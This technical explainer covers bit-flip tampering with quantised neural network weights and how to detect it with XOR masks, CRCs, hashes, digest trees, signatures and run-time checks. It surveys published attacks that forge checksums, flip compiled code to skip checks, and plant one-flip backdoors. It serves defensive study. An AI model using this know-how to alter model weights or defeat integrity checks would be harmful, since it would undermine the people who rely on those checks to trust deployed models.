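# Detecting tampering in neural network weights stored in fixed-point format

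## Fixed-point weights and what a flipped bit does

A neural network turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are learned during training. Training normally uses weights of 16 or 32 bits each. Before a network goes into a phone, a car or a server, engineers often convert the weights to small integers, usually of 8 bits, to save memory and computation. This conversion is called quantisation. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

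Tampering here means changing the stored integers after the network's owner has finished with them. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 chosen bits out of 93 million in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from about 70% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Detecting such changes starts with understanding what each stored bit contributes to a weight.

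### From a real number to eight bits

A quantiser divides each weight $w$ by a scale factor $s$, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clips whatever falls outside the range of the format:

$$q = \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{round}(w/s),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\big)$$

Memory holds the integer $q$. Multiplying back gives $\hat{w} = s\,q$, which is close to the original weight but rarely equal to it.

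Suppose the largest weight in a layer, ignoring sign, is 0.635. A common method sets the scale factor $s$ by dividing that maximum by 127, the largest signed 8-bit value, which gives $s = 0.005$. Dividing a weight of 0.4237 by $s$ gives 84.74, which rounds to 85, so the network computes with 0.425. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, here 0.0025. A smaller scale factor would make the steps finer but push the largest weights out of range. With $s = 0.004$, the weight 0.635 would be clipped to 127, which represents 0.508. Nagel and colleagues treat the choice of scale as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error.

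The scale factor may apply to a whole layer, one channel of a layer, or a short block of weights. Smaller groups usually preserve accuracy better but require more scale factors to be stored. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard by Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), assigns one scale factor to every 32 weights. According to *Quantization Schemes*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its TensorRT inference software, 4-bit weights can use blocks of 64 or 128.

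In strict fixed-point arithmetic, the scale factor must be a power of two. *Trained Quantization Thresholds for Accurate and Efficient Fixed-Point Inference* (2019) sets $s = 2^{-f}$, where $f$ is the number of fractional bits, so that hardware can rescale by shifting bits instead of multiplying. The 8-bit integer format in the MX standard also works this way, with one sign bit, one integer bit and six fractional bits, plus a power-of-two scale for each block. Most quantised networks don't restrict the scale to powers of two. NVIDIA, for example, stores the scale for 8-bit integers as a 16- or 32-bit floating-point number. Papers on bit flips tend to use "fixed-point" for both cases, as Rakin and colleagues do with a real-valued step size. The distinction hardly matters for the stored integers, because a flip moves the integer by the same number of steps whatever the step size.

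Signed integers need a code for negative numbers, and the usual one is two's complement. For a weight with $b$ bits, written $x_{b-1} \dots x_1 x_0$ from the top bit down, the integer is

$$q = -2^{\,b-1}x_{b-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{b-2} 2^i x_i .$$

Every bit has a positive place value except the top one, which has a negative place value and so also serves as the sign bit. With 8 bits, the range is −128 to 127.

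That leaves one more negative value than positive, and formats treat it differently. NVIDIA clips to the full range, Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* keeps weights between −127 and 127, and the MX standard lets implementers choose. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the asymmetric range usually does no harm when a network runs, but biases the gradients in 8-bit training. Excluding −128 also helps slightly with detection. A correct quantiser following Google's rule never writes that value, whose code is 1000 0000, so finding it means something went wrong. Flipping the top bit of a zero weight produces this code.

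### One flip, position by position

Flipping bit $j$ changes the integer by $2^j$ and the weight by $s \cdot 2^j$. The weight increases if the bit was 0 and decreases if it was 1, except for the top bit, where the directions are reversed.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, illustrate the attack with a weight of 85 that one flip turns into −43. In binary, 85 is 0101 0101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Setting the top bit gives 1101 0101, which is 85 − 128 = −43. With the scale factor of 0.005 from above, the weight goes from 0.425 to −0.215. The other seven bits do less:

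| Bit flipped | New code | New integer | Change in steps | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (top) | 1101 0101 | −43 | −128 | −0.215 |
| 6 | 0001 0101 | 21 | −64 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0111 0101 | 117 | +32 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0100 0101 | 69 | −16 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0101 1101 | 93 | +8 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0101 0001 | 81 | −4 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0101 0111 | 87 | +2 | 0.435 |
| 0 | 0101 0100 | 84 | −1 | 0.420 |

The bits at the same position in each of a layer's weights form a bit plane, so an 8-bit layer has eight planes. Flipping a bit changes its weight by 128 steps in the top plane and by one step in the bottom plane.

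A top-bit flip also reverses how weights rank by magnitude. A weight $q$ changes sign and its magnitude becomes $128 - |q|$ (zero becomes −128), so 3 becomes −125 and 127 becomes −1. Weights near zero, which had almost no influence on the output, end up among the strongest in the layer.

Zhang and colleagues show the consequence on a small network with 4-bit weights. One output-layer weight is stored as −1 (1111 in binary), with a scale factor of 1/7. For the input (1, 1), the two outputs are 0 and −0.14, and the network picks the first class because its output is higher. Flipping the weight's top bit gives 0111, or 7, which becomes 1 after scaling. The outputs are then 0 and 1, and the network picks the second class. Flipping any other bit in that weight would have left it negative and the decision unchanged.

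### Why floating point fails differently

The fixed-point format limits how much even a top-bit flip can change a weight. When the scale factor is the largest weight divided by 127, one flip can change a weight by at most 128/127 of that largest weight, and the result lies at most one step outside the layer's original range.

Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. They store a sign, a mantissa (the significant digits) and an exponent, and the value is roughly $\pm\, 1.m \times 2^{\,e - \text{bias}}$. In the standard 32-bit format, 0.425 is $1.7 \times 2^{-2}$, with a stored exponent of 125, or 0111 1101. Flipping the top exponent bit makes that 253, and the weight becomes $1.7 \times 2^{126}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{38}$. A single weight of that size overwhelms the values computed downstream of it. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight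 was enough to make ResNet-18 malfunction. In the 8-bit integer version, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Quantised networks are therefore robust to random flips, but they are much less robust to an attacker who picks the bits.

Quantised networks often store their scale factors in floating point. A flip in a scale factor changes every weight in its group. The MX standard stores the scale as a bare 8-bit exponent. A scale of 1/4 has the code 0111 1101, and flipping the top bit changes the scale to $2^{126}$. A scale of 1 has the code 0111 1111, and the same flip produces the code reserved for "not a number", which makes all 32 weights in the block invalid. A check that covers only the integers would miss these flips.

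Some hardware uses small formats other than the 8-bit integer. Chen and colleagues describe a shift in recent hardware, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, towards floating-point weights of 8 bits or fewer, although they measured better results with integers at 8 bits. In the common 8-bit floating-point layout with four exponent bits, one flip can turn 1 into 256. That is far smaller than $10^{38}$, but the pattern of damage still differs from the one in the table above.

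### Counting changed bits

Given a trusted copy of the weights, finding the changed bits takes a single operation, the exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applied to the stored weights and the trusted copy, it produces the difference mask, with a 1 at every changed bit. For 85 and −43 the mask is

$$0101\,0101 \oplus 1101\,0101 = 1000\,0000 .$$

The number of 1s in the mask is the Hamming distance between the two versions. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance to measure an attacker's effort, because it is the smallest number of bit flips needed to turn one version into the other.

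Hamming distance measures effort and says almost nothing about numerical change. Going from 85 to −43 takes one flip and covers 128 steps. Going from −1 to 0 covers one step, but the codes are 1111 1111 and 0000 0000, so all eight bits change. Velčický and colleagues give milder cases: 7 to 6 is one flip, while −7 to −6 is two. Here are four weights from an imaginary layer, before and after:

| Before | After | Difference mask | Bits changed | Steps moved |
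|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −43 | 1000 0000 | 1 | 128 |
| −1 | 0 | 1111 1111 | 8 | 1 |
| −7 | −6 | 0000 0011 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0000 0000 | 0 | 0 |

The Hamming distance over the four weights is 11, and the bit that matters most adds only 1 to it. Ranking the changes by bit count would put the wrong weight first. Comparing the values with a tolerance of, say, two steps would catch the 85 but miss ten of the eleven changed bits. The right measure depends on the purpose. Any 1 in the mask shows that the weights have changed. Estimating harm requires the positions of the 1s and the original values, because the mask gives the size of each bit's change but not its direction.

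The mask also shows only the net result, because flips that cancel each other leave no trace in the weights. In one of Rakin and colleagues' trials, on a 4-bit network, the search made 23 flips but the final Hamming distance was 21, because two of the flips hit the same bit.

### Where changes happen, and the two ways a check can fail

Weights can change at several points between training and use. Someone with write access can edit the model file on disk, and a fault or someone who controls the channel can alter the file in transfer. Once the network is running, its weights are in main memory, where bits can flip long after the file has passed a check. Faults can also occur during inference, when the network processes inputs. Zhang and colleagues mention changes to activations, the intermediate values a network computes, and Velčický and colleagues list attacks that make the processor skip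 instructions. Neither changes the stored weights, so comparing weights will not detect them.

Most research on bit flips in memory assumes Rowhammer, a fault in DRAM, the type of chip that makes up most main memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in nearby rows and can flip bits there, so a program may alter data that it has no permission to write. Researchers make different assumptions about how much control this gives an attacker. Zhang and colleagues stress that attackers don't fully control the number or location of the flips, and by default they allow for one altered parameter. Velčický and colleagues want a defence that survives the worst case, so they assume the attacker can flip any bit in data memory.

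Three questions about a set of weights are easily confused. The first is whether anything has changed. This can be answered by comparing the weights with a trusted record, which can be as short as a digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The second is whether somebody intended the change. Memory faults also flip bits, and a single flipped bit doesn't show what caused it, so the evidence has to come from the pattern of flips. For instance, known attacks favor top bits. The third is whether either question can be answered when no original exists. This is much harder. In the running example, 1101 0101 is a valid code for −43, a layer may hold thousands of weights with that value, and nothing in the eight bits shows that this one used to be 85.

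A check raises a false alarm when it reports a change in weights that have not changed, and it misses when it fails to report a change that did happen. The same terms apply to judging intent, where blaming an attacker for a memory error is a false alarm and attributing an attack to faulty memory is a miss. A device that runs a check every minute with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will average between one and two false alarms a day, and its operators will soon stop investigating them. The measured miss rate depends on which changes the test included. For example, a check that catches every flip in the top bit plane may still miss every flip in the bottom one.

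## Comparing weights with a trusted record

The XOR comparison from the previous section locates every changed bit, and the full copy also supplies the correct values for repair. However, 8 GiB of weights need another 8 GiB of storage that the attacker cannot write to, and each check has to read both copies. Shorter records take less space, but most of them cannot be used to locate the change.

| Trusted record | Size for 8 GiB of weights | Locates a change | What an attacker needs to pass the check |
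|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, compared by XOR | 8 GiB | To the bit | Write access to the copy |
| 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC) | 4 bytes | No | Control of a few dozen extra bits |
| SHA-256 digest | 32 bytes | No | Write access to the digest |
| Keyed authentication code | 16–32 bytes and a secret key | No | The key |
| Tree of SHA-256 digests, one per 4 KiB block | 32 bytes trusted, 128 MiB in all | To the block | Write access to the top digest |

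The last column assumes that the program doing the comparison runs as written. Compiled networks put that assumption in doubt, as described further down.

### Why a CRC catches accidents and not forgers

A CRC treats the stored bits as the coefficients of a long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. The arithmetic is modulo 2, so addition is XOR. A standard 32-bit CRC detects every single-bit flip and every burst of errors that fits within 32 consecutive bits. It misses heavier random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases, which is why network links and disks rely on CRCs.

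The weakness is that the calculation is linear. If $w$ is the original bit string and $d$ the difference mask, then

$$\mathrm{CRC}(w \oplus d) = \mathrm{CRC}(w) \oplus L(d),$$

where $L(d)$ is the XOR of fixed contributions, one for each flipped position. The original weights drop out of $L(d)$ altogether. A set of flips passes the check exactly when its contributions cancel to zero.

A toy 3-bit CRC with the polynomial $x^3 + x + 1$ shows the effect on the weight of 85 from the previous section. From the top bit down, the eight bit positions contribute 011, 100, 010, 001, 101, 111, 110 and 011. The code for 85 is 0101 0101, and XORing the contributions of its four 1s gives a CRC of 001. Flipping the top bit changes the weight to −43 and the CRC to 010, so the check detects the change. But the bottom bit also contributes 011, so flipping both bits leaves the CRC at 001, and the check passes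 even though the weight has moved 129 steps to −44.

A real 32-bit CRC can be forged in the same way, with more compensating bits. Matching it means solving 32 linear equations, which always have a solution if the attacker can flip 32 spare bits whose effects on the CRC are linearly independent. The solution flips about half of them. If these are low bits, flipping them hardly affects the network. Moving the CRC to trusted storage doesn't help, because the forged weights produce the original value. Somebody editing a file can flip any bit, but a Rowhammer attacker may be unable to complete the forgery, because it requires susceptible memory cells in all the right places. The shorter checksums that some defences compute over small groups of weights are covered later.

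### Digests, keys and trees

Flipping one input bit of SHA-256 changes about half of the 256 output bits, and which bits change depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker has no fixed contributions to cancel. The best known way to find altered weights that match a given digest is to try candidates, each of which succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$. An attacker who also supplies the original network needs only to find any two networks that share a digest, which takes about $2^{128}$ trials, still far too many to be feasible.

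A digest has to be stored where an attacker can't change it, since anybody can compute a new one for altered weights. A keyed authentication code is computed with a secret key, so it can be stored next to the weights in memory that the attacker controls, as long as the attacker can't get the key. An attacker could still restore an old version of the weights along with its old code, or swap two blocks and their codes, so designers include the version and the address in the calculation. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting language models in accelerator memory, assumes an attacker who can do all of this and ties each check to a region, a format and a version.

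A tree of digests can locate a change. A program splits the weights into blocks and computes a digest of each block, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains at the top. With 4 KiB blocks, 8 GiB of weights have about two million blocks and 21 levels above them. Only the top digest needs protection, because a change anywhere below alters it. To find one changed block, the program compares the recomputed tree with the stored one and follows the mismatch down, which takes 21 steps. Checking a single block against the top digest requires 21 neighbouring digests, or 672 bytes.

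### Signing model files

A digital signature works like a keyed code, except that the publisher signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Model publishers have begun to sign their models in a common format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A signing tool computes a digest for every file in the model's directory, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The tool stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

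The manifest covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizers (which turn text into the numbers a language model takes as input). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its digest. A failed check can therefore identify which file is affected, but not where in the file the change is.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, and users check the files they download. This protects against a tampered download or a compromised mirror, but not against changes to the weights once they are in memory. Sharif makes the same point about signatures on stored files and proposes signing a model's outputs as well. That proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the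 Internet Engineering Task Force and has not been adopted as a standard.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose a server checks its weights at 9:00, finds a match and loads them. A bit flipped at 9:05 affects every answer until somebody checks again or reloads the model. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

A large model's weights can be changed after they are checked but before the model gives its first answer. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that computing a SHA-256 digest of 100 GB takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. The weights are then copied to the graphics processor (GPU) that will use them, and an attacker with access to that path or to GPU memory can change them. Spoczynski and Melara propose building the digest tree on the GPU, where the weights already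 are, but the GPU then has to be trustworthy too. They list hardware attestation, a signed statement from the chip about what it is running, as a future capability that depends on Intel's TDX Connect technology.

Repeating the check shortens the time that tampering can go undetected but doesn't eliminate it. A monitor that runs every 30 seconds, an interval Spoczynski and Melara use in an example command, can let through up to 30 seconds of bad outputs. To prevent this, the system has to check the weights used for each answer before releasing that answer.

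*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) recomputes a hash of every layer after each inference and compares it with a stored value before returning the result. If the values differ, the software can reload the correct weights. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker using Rowhammer can't flip a bit, let the network run and flip it back before the check, because Rowhammer flips a given memory cell in only one direction.

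The cost was the main problem. The paper puts the slowdown at up to 7 times before optimisation, and its own measurements are slightly worse. For VGG-11, an image classifier, hashing with SHA-256 took 164 milliseconds on top of an inference time of 21, which is nearly 8 times as long again. These are the times in milliseconds for one image on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, with 8-bit weights:

| Network | Inference alone | SHA-256 check | xxHash check | xxHash check with tree |
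|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 | 28.72 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 | 74.29 | 12.52 | 0.19 |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 | 164.20 | 22.12 | 0.37 |

Two changes brought the added time below 2%. One was to replace SHA-256 with xxHash, a much faster hash function that nobody designed to resist forgery. The other was a two-level tree. A hash function works through its input block by block, so one large layer keeps a single GPU thread busy while thousands sit idle. Splitting $n$ blocks into $c$ chunks lets the threads hash the chunks in parallel, after which one thread hashes the $c$ results. If each step takes time $t$, the total is

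$$\left(\frac{n}{c} - 1\right)t + (c - 1)\,t,$$

which is smallest when $c = \sqrt{n}$. VGG-11's largest layer has 2,359,296 weights, or 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. With 192 chunks, the number of sequential steps drops from 36,863 to 382. The measured gain from the tree on this network was a factor of 60.

Giving up SHA-256 weakens the protection by an amount that depends on the attacker. ModelShield stores its hashes in the same memory as the weights and uses no key, so anyone who can write to that memory can replace the hashes. Guo and colleagues justify this storage scheme only for Rowhammer attacks. To make a stored SHA-256 digest match altered weights, an attacker would have to flip about 128 of its 256 bits. A digest fits within one memory row, and they argue that all cells in a row flip in the same direction. The attack would therefore succeed only if all 128 bits needed to flip the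 same way, which has a probability of $2 \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-127}$.

They don't repeat the calculation for xxHash, whose output has 64 bits. By the same reasoning, about 32 bits would have to change, and the chance is $2^{-31}$, or about one in two billion. A computer could search through that many candidate changes in advance, so the better protection is that all 32 cells would also have to be susceptible to Rowhammer. In the survey data that *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses for its simulations, even the worst of 40 memory modules had only about 65 susceptible bits per million.

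### Checking weights as the accelerator reads them

ModelShield reads all the weights a second time for every answer. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this would mean a second pass through gigabytes of memory for every token. Hardware can avoid the extra pass by checking the weights on their way to the processor.

The difficulty is choosing how much data each keyed code should cover. Small blocks let the chip verify data as it arrives but need more codes, which add memory traffic. With large blocks, the chip has to hold back a whole block until its code matches. Qi and colleagues compare their design with a compromise that has a 32-bit code for every 256 bytes and a 128-bit code for every 8 KiB. The compromise increases memory traffic by 1.76%. In simulations of the circuit, it added 1.95% to the time for reading the 4-bit weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B,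 a small language model. Their own design added 0.41%, mainly because it hides the short codes in the low bits of the weights, a technique described in a later section.

In this design, computation may begin once the short codes pass, but no result leaves the chip until the 128-bit code has matched. The key locks after 64 failures, so an attacker guessing the 128-bit code has at most a $64 \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-122}$ chance of success. These results are for a proposed circuit that existing GPUs don't contain.

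Such a circuit can't be added to a phone that has already been sold, and checking everything in software may take too long. *AttestLLM* (2025) therefore checks only a few selected layers at a time. A timer inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the main operating system cannot interfere with, regularly triggers the check, and a mismatch stops inference. A bit flip in any other layer goes unnoticed until a later check includes that layer.

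### What else the record has to cover

A digest of the integer weights alone misses changes to scale factors, biases and zero points, the offsets that some quantisers add. Biases, which a layer adds to its sums, are often 32-bit integers, so flipping a high-order bit in one can outweigh everything the weights contribute. Qi and colleagues protect scale factors and zero points in a separate memory region. A signed manifest covers everything in the files it lists, but a run-time check covers only the memory its programmer included.

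The largest omission in a weight comparison is the code that runs the network. Compilers such as TVM and Glow can turn a trained network into a standalone program whose machine code fixes the order of operations, the loops and the arithmetic. Bit flips in that code can ruin the network while every weight stays correct. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), examined 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable code bits in each. In Rowhammer experiments on real DDR4 memory, they needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a network to random guessing. The attacker had to know the network's structure but not its weights.

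Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every code bit of 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits could each reduce the network to guessing. They report no notable difference between quantised and floating-point networks, but their counts differ for some networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, quantisation lowered the share from 2.79% to 0.52% for DenseNet121 and from 3.52% to 2.17% for ResNet50. Even the lowest share amounts to almost 14,000 bits. Fixed-point weights give little protection here, because the flip changes the code and leaves the weights intact.

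A bit flip in the program's code can also disable the check, even if the trusted digest of the weights is correct. Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which a single flip turns an instruction that copies a value into one that ends the function early. The rest of the function never runs, including any checksum comparison it contains.

Their answer, BitShield, has two parts. Before each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code and deliberately crashes if the value is wrong. Since one flip could skip this comparison, a second check watches how the network behaves. For each input, it measures how far the output probabilities $y$ are from an even guess $u$, computes how strongly that distance depends on the last layer's weights $w_n$, and adds up the absolute values:

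$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u, y)}{\partial w_n} \right\rVert_1$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The program raises an alarm if the result falls outside the range seen on the training data, widened by a margin.

The behaviour check uses the code checksum in its calculation, so there is no separate checksum comparison for an attacker to skip. The compiler XORs each number $v$ that the check needs with the correct checksum $c_0$, and the running program XORs the result with the checksum $c$ that it has just computed. Since $(v \oplus c_0) \oplus c$ equals $v$ only when $c = c_0$, altered code gives the check wrong numbers and sets off the alarm.

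In simulated Rowhammer attacks on networks protected by BitShield, an attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points without raising an alarm. No attacks on code succeeded, but attacks on weights succeeded 7.48% of the time, and up to 24.8% for one network. The average slowdown was 2.47%. BitShield's exact check therefore covers code, while its protection of weights is statistical and weaker than a digest would give.

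The tests by Chen, Yuan and colleagues have two limits that matter for fixed-point networks. They left out the quantised programs, and they used Adler-32, a checksum made of two running sums. An informed attacker can choose changes that leave both sums the same, much as with a CRC. The simulated attackers knew the defence, but they built their plans from code bits that caused no alarm when flipped individually, so they would have missed sets of flips that cancel only in combination.

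### What a match proves

A match shows that the weights equal the recorded ones, but not that the recorded ones were sound. Two studies show the extent of this limitation.

Dong, Qiu and colleagues, in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), consider an attacker who trains two versions of a model that differ in as few bits as possible. The released version classifies all images normally, while the second misclassifies one image chosen in advance, such as a particular stop sign. For an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, turning the released version into the second took 1.17 bit flips on average over 1,000 chosen images. The other bit-flip attacks in the comparison needed between 38 and 73 flips on the same network after normal training.

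The released version has a valid signature, because the publisher signed exactly these weights, and a backdoor detector flagged none of the 100 models tested in each of eight setups. An exact comparison still catches the attack if the comparison runs after the flip and before the network uses the weights, so a check at loading is too early. Brief retraining on 128 clean images reduced the success rate of the planned flip to between 21% and 51%, but retraining also changes the weights, so the user has to make a new record.

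Quantisation itself can also cause the harm, without any bit flips. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), trained networks to work well in 32-bit floating point and fail after quantisation. Their ResNet-18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0%, which is chance level, at 8 bits. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 93.6% in both formats. Another version misclassified every image in one class at 8 bits but kept 92.4% accuracy on the rest, so a quick test of overall accuracy could miss the failure.

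A user who checks the 32-bit file against its signature, converts it and records a digest of the result can still have a broken network, even though both records are valid. Comparing bits cannot reveal the problem, because nobody tampered with them. Qi and colleagues accordingly do not design for malicious models that somebody has authorised. Detecting these requires testing the 8-bit version that will run, and the record should cover those same bits.

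Legitimate conversion causes the opposite problem, a mismatch without tampering. The weight of 0.4237 from the previous section becomes 85 with a scale factor of 0.005. With a scale factor of 0.004, perhaps because the weight now shares its scale with a different group, it becomes 106. The network computes with 0.424 instead of 0.425, a negligible difference, but the codes 0101 0101 and 0110 1010 differ in six of eight bits. Every digest changes, and an XOR shows differences across the whole layer. The next section covers the patterns that such requantisation leaves.

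Spoczynski and Melara conclude that weights need a new measurement and a new signature after each conversion, pruning or round of fine-tuning. If the owner can repeat a conversion and get identical bits, comparing the two results is enough to verify the conversion. Otherwise, the only evidence linking the new record to the old one is a statement from whoever converted the file.

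## Which bits deliberate changes affect

When a comparison with the trusted record fails, the difference mask is the first evidence of what happened. Ruining a network by flipping a few bits leaves a very different mask from retraining it and writing the result back. Both changes are deliberate, but harmless retraining can change more bits than sabotage, so a simple count of changed bits can make it look worse.

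### How a search for damaging flips arrives at the top bit

Testing every possible flip in a network with 93 million weight bits would take too long, so attackers estimate the damage first. They use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. If the loss rises by $g$ for each step that a stored integer goes up, a flip that moves the integer by $\Delta q$ changes the loss by roughly

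$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \Delta q, \qquad |\Delta q| = 2^j \text{ for bit } j.$$

Within one weight, the top bit has twice the estimated effect of the bit below it and 128 times that of the bottom bit.

Progressive bit search, which Rakin and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks the bits of each layer by this estimate. The estimate extends a slope over as many as 128 steps and can be badly wrong, so the method also tests the best candidate in each layer. It flips that bit, measures the loss on a sample of 128 or 256 images, and flips it back. After testing every layer, it reapplies the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the search on the damaged network.

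The direction of the change also matters. Flipping the top bit always lowers a weight that is zero or positive and raises a negative one. If the loss rises by 0.0015 for each step that a weight of 60 goes up, flipping the top bit lowers the weight to −68 and, by the estimate, reduces the loss. The best remaining choice is bit 6, which raises the weight by 64 steps to 124 and the loss by about 0.096. If the loss rises by only 0.001 for each step that a weight of 5 goes down, flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128 steps to −123 and raises the estimated loss by 0.128. The search therefore ranks this flip higher despite the smaller gradient.

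This explains why the search tends to pick top bits. It doesn't explain why the search would pick small weights, because flipping the top bit changes a weight of 5 and a weight of 100 by the same 128 steps. Attacks may hit small weights mainly because most weights in a trained layer are small.

### What the attack counts show

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, ran progressive bit search 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers, with 10 flips per run, to find out what their checksum-based detector would need to catch. Ten flips reduced the average accuracy of ResNet-20 from over 90% to 18.01% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reduced ResNet-18 from about 70% to 0.18%. The 1,000 flips on each network were distributed as follows:

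| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit from 1 to 0 (raises a negative weight) | 666 | 897 |
| Top bit from 0 to 1 (lowers a zero or positive weight) | 334 | 16 |
| Any other bit | 0 | 87 |
| Original weight between −32 and 32 | 844 | 936 |

If the flips were spread evenly over the eight positions, about 125 would hit the top bit. The actual figures are 1,000 and 913.

The published value ranges for ResNet-18 cover only 979 of the 1,000 flips. The 897 top-bit flips from 1 to 0 must have hit negative weights, but the ranges include only 876 negative weights, so the missing 21 were apparently negative too. That leaves 103 positive weights, which matches the 16 top-bit flips from 0 to 1 plus the 87 flips of other bits. The attack therefore probably flipped lower bits in positive weights that it needed to raise, because flipping the top bit would have made those weights negative.

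Almost every top-bit flip in ResNet-18 raised a weight. One likely reason is that these networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, after most layers. Raising a weight can make a layer's output very large, but lowering it can't bring the output below zero.

The last row of the table shows where the changed weights end up. Flipping the top bit of any weight between −32 and 32 gives it a magnitude between 96 and 128, and few weights in an ordinary layer are that large. The row doesn't establish a preference for small weights without a comparison to the share of all weights in the same range, and Li and colleagues say that most weights cluster around zero.

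Velčický and colleagues counted many more attacks, with more varied aims, before designing an encoding that makes such changes require more bit flips. They ran 7,500 attacks, 3,700 on 8-bit networks and the rest on 4-bit ones, using three methods. Progressive bit search is meant to ruin the whole network. Its targeted successor pushes images from one class or from all classes into a class the attacker chooses. The third method treats the choice of bits as an optimisation problem and changes the answer for a single image.

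In the 8-bit networks, the attacks changed 158,310 weights, and 80.4% of these changes affected the top bit. In the 4-bit networks, the share was 71.4%. The preference for the top bit in the 4-bit networks is weaker than this share suggests, since one bit in four is a top bit, compared with one in eight in the 8-bit networks.

Both counts come from simulated attacks on image classifiers. The attacker knew all the weights, could flip any bit and had no reason to avoid top bits. The counts therefore give similar results for an unconstrained attacker, but provide little evidence about which bits an attacker would flip if they expected a check on the top bit plane.

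Li and colleagues count flips and end every run after 10, while Velčický and colleagues count changed weights, some with several changed bits, and continue most attacks until they reach their goal. In their tests, progressive bit search needed 19 flips on average for the 8-bit ResNet-20. For VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it needed 428 on average and 1,106 in the longest run. Going by the paper's averages, the roughly 400 attacks on that network account for almost half of all flips in the 8-bit tests. The 80.4% figure therefore describes long attacks more than short ones.

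The number of changed bits per weight also depends on the method. In the 4-bit tests, about 20% of the weights changed by progressive bit search had more than one changed bit, compared with less than 1% for the other methods. None of the attacks on 8-bit networks changed more than four bits in one weight. On the 8-bit ResNet-20, changing the answer for a single image took 6.24 flips on average and as few as two, and a percentage of top bits means very little when only two bits are flipped.

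### What the memory chip allows

These simulations assume that an attacker can flip any bit. On a real memory chip, Rowhammer affects only some cells, and a given cell flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) restricted the search to flips that the target machine's memory could produce. The machine manages memory in 4 KiB pages, each holding 4,096 8-bit weights, or 32,768 bits. A flip was possible only if the memory had a susceptible cell at the same bit position within a page, and that cell flipped in the required direction. The search also allowed only one flip per page. If a candidate failed these tests, the search tried the next best.

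The restrictions made little difference on memory with many susceptible cells. Yao and colleagues used a memory module with about 600,000 such cells, an average of 18 for each position in a page. They tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, and 2 to 24 flips were enough to reduce each network to guessing or worse. ResNet-20 took 21 flips, compared with 20 when the search could choose any bit.

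Yao and colleagues repeated the search using only a fraction of these cells. With one cell in 100, ResNet-20's accuracy fell to 15.75%, somewhat above the 10% expected from guessing. With one in 1,000, the attack on it failed. At that density, there is only about one susceptible cell for every 55 positions in a page, and ResNet-20's 270,000 weights fill just 66 pages. The accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 still collapsed, as both are much larger and gave the search more bits to choose from.

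The restrictions can also change the mask. If a top bit has no matching cell, the search must use another weight or a lower bit. The paper gives each flip's location within its page, so readers can check how often this happened. In three alternative sets of flips for VGG-16, 45 of the 51 flips have the same position within their byte. This is presumably the top bit, so the usual pattern held on this module. More than 70% of the flips went from 1 to 0, which was also the more common direction in the counts by Li and colleagues.

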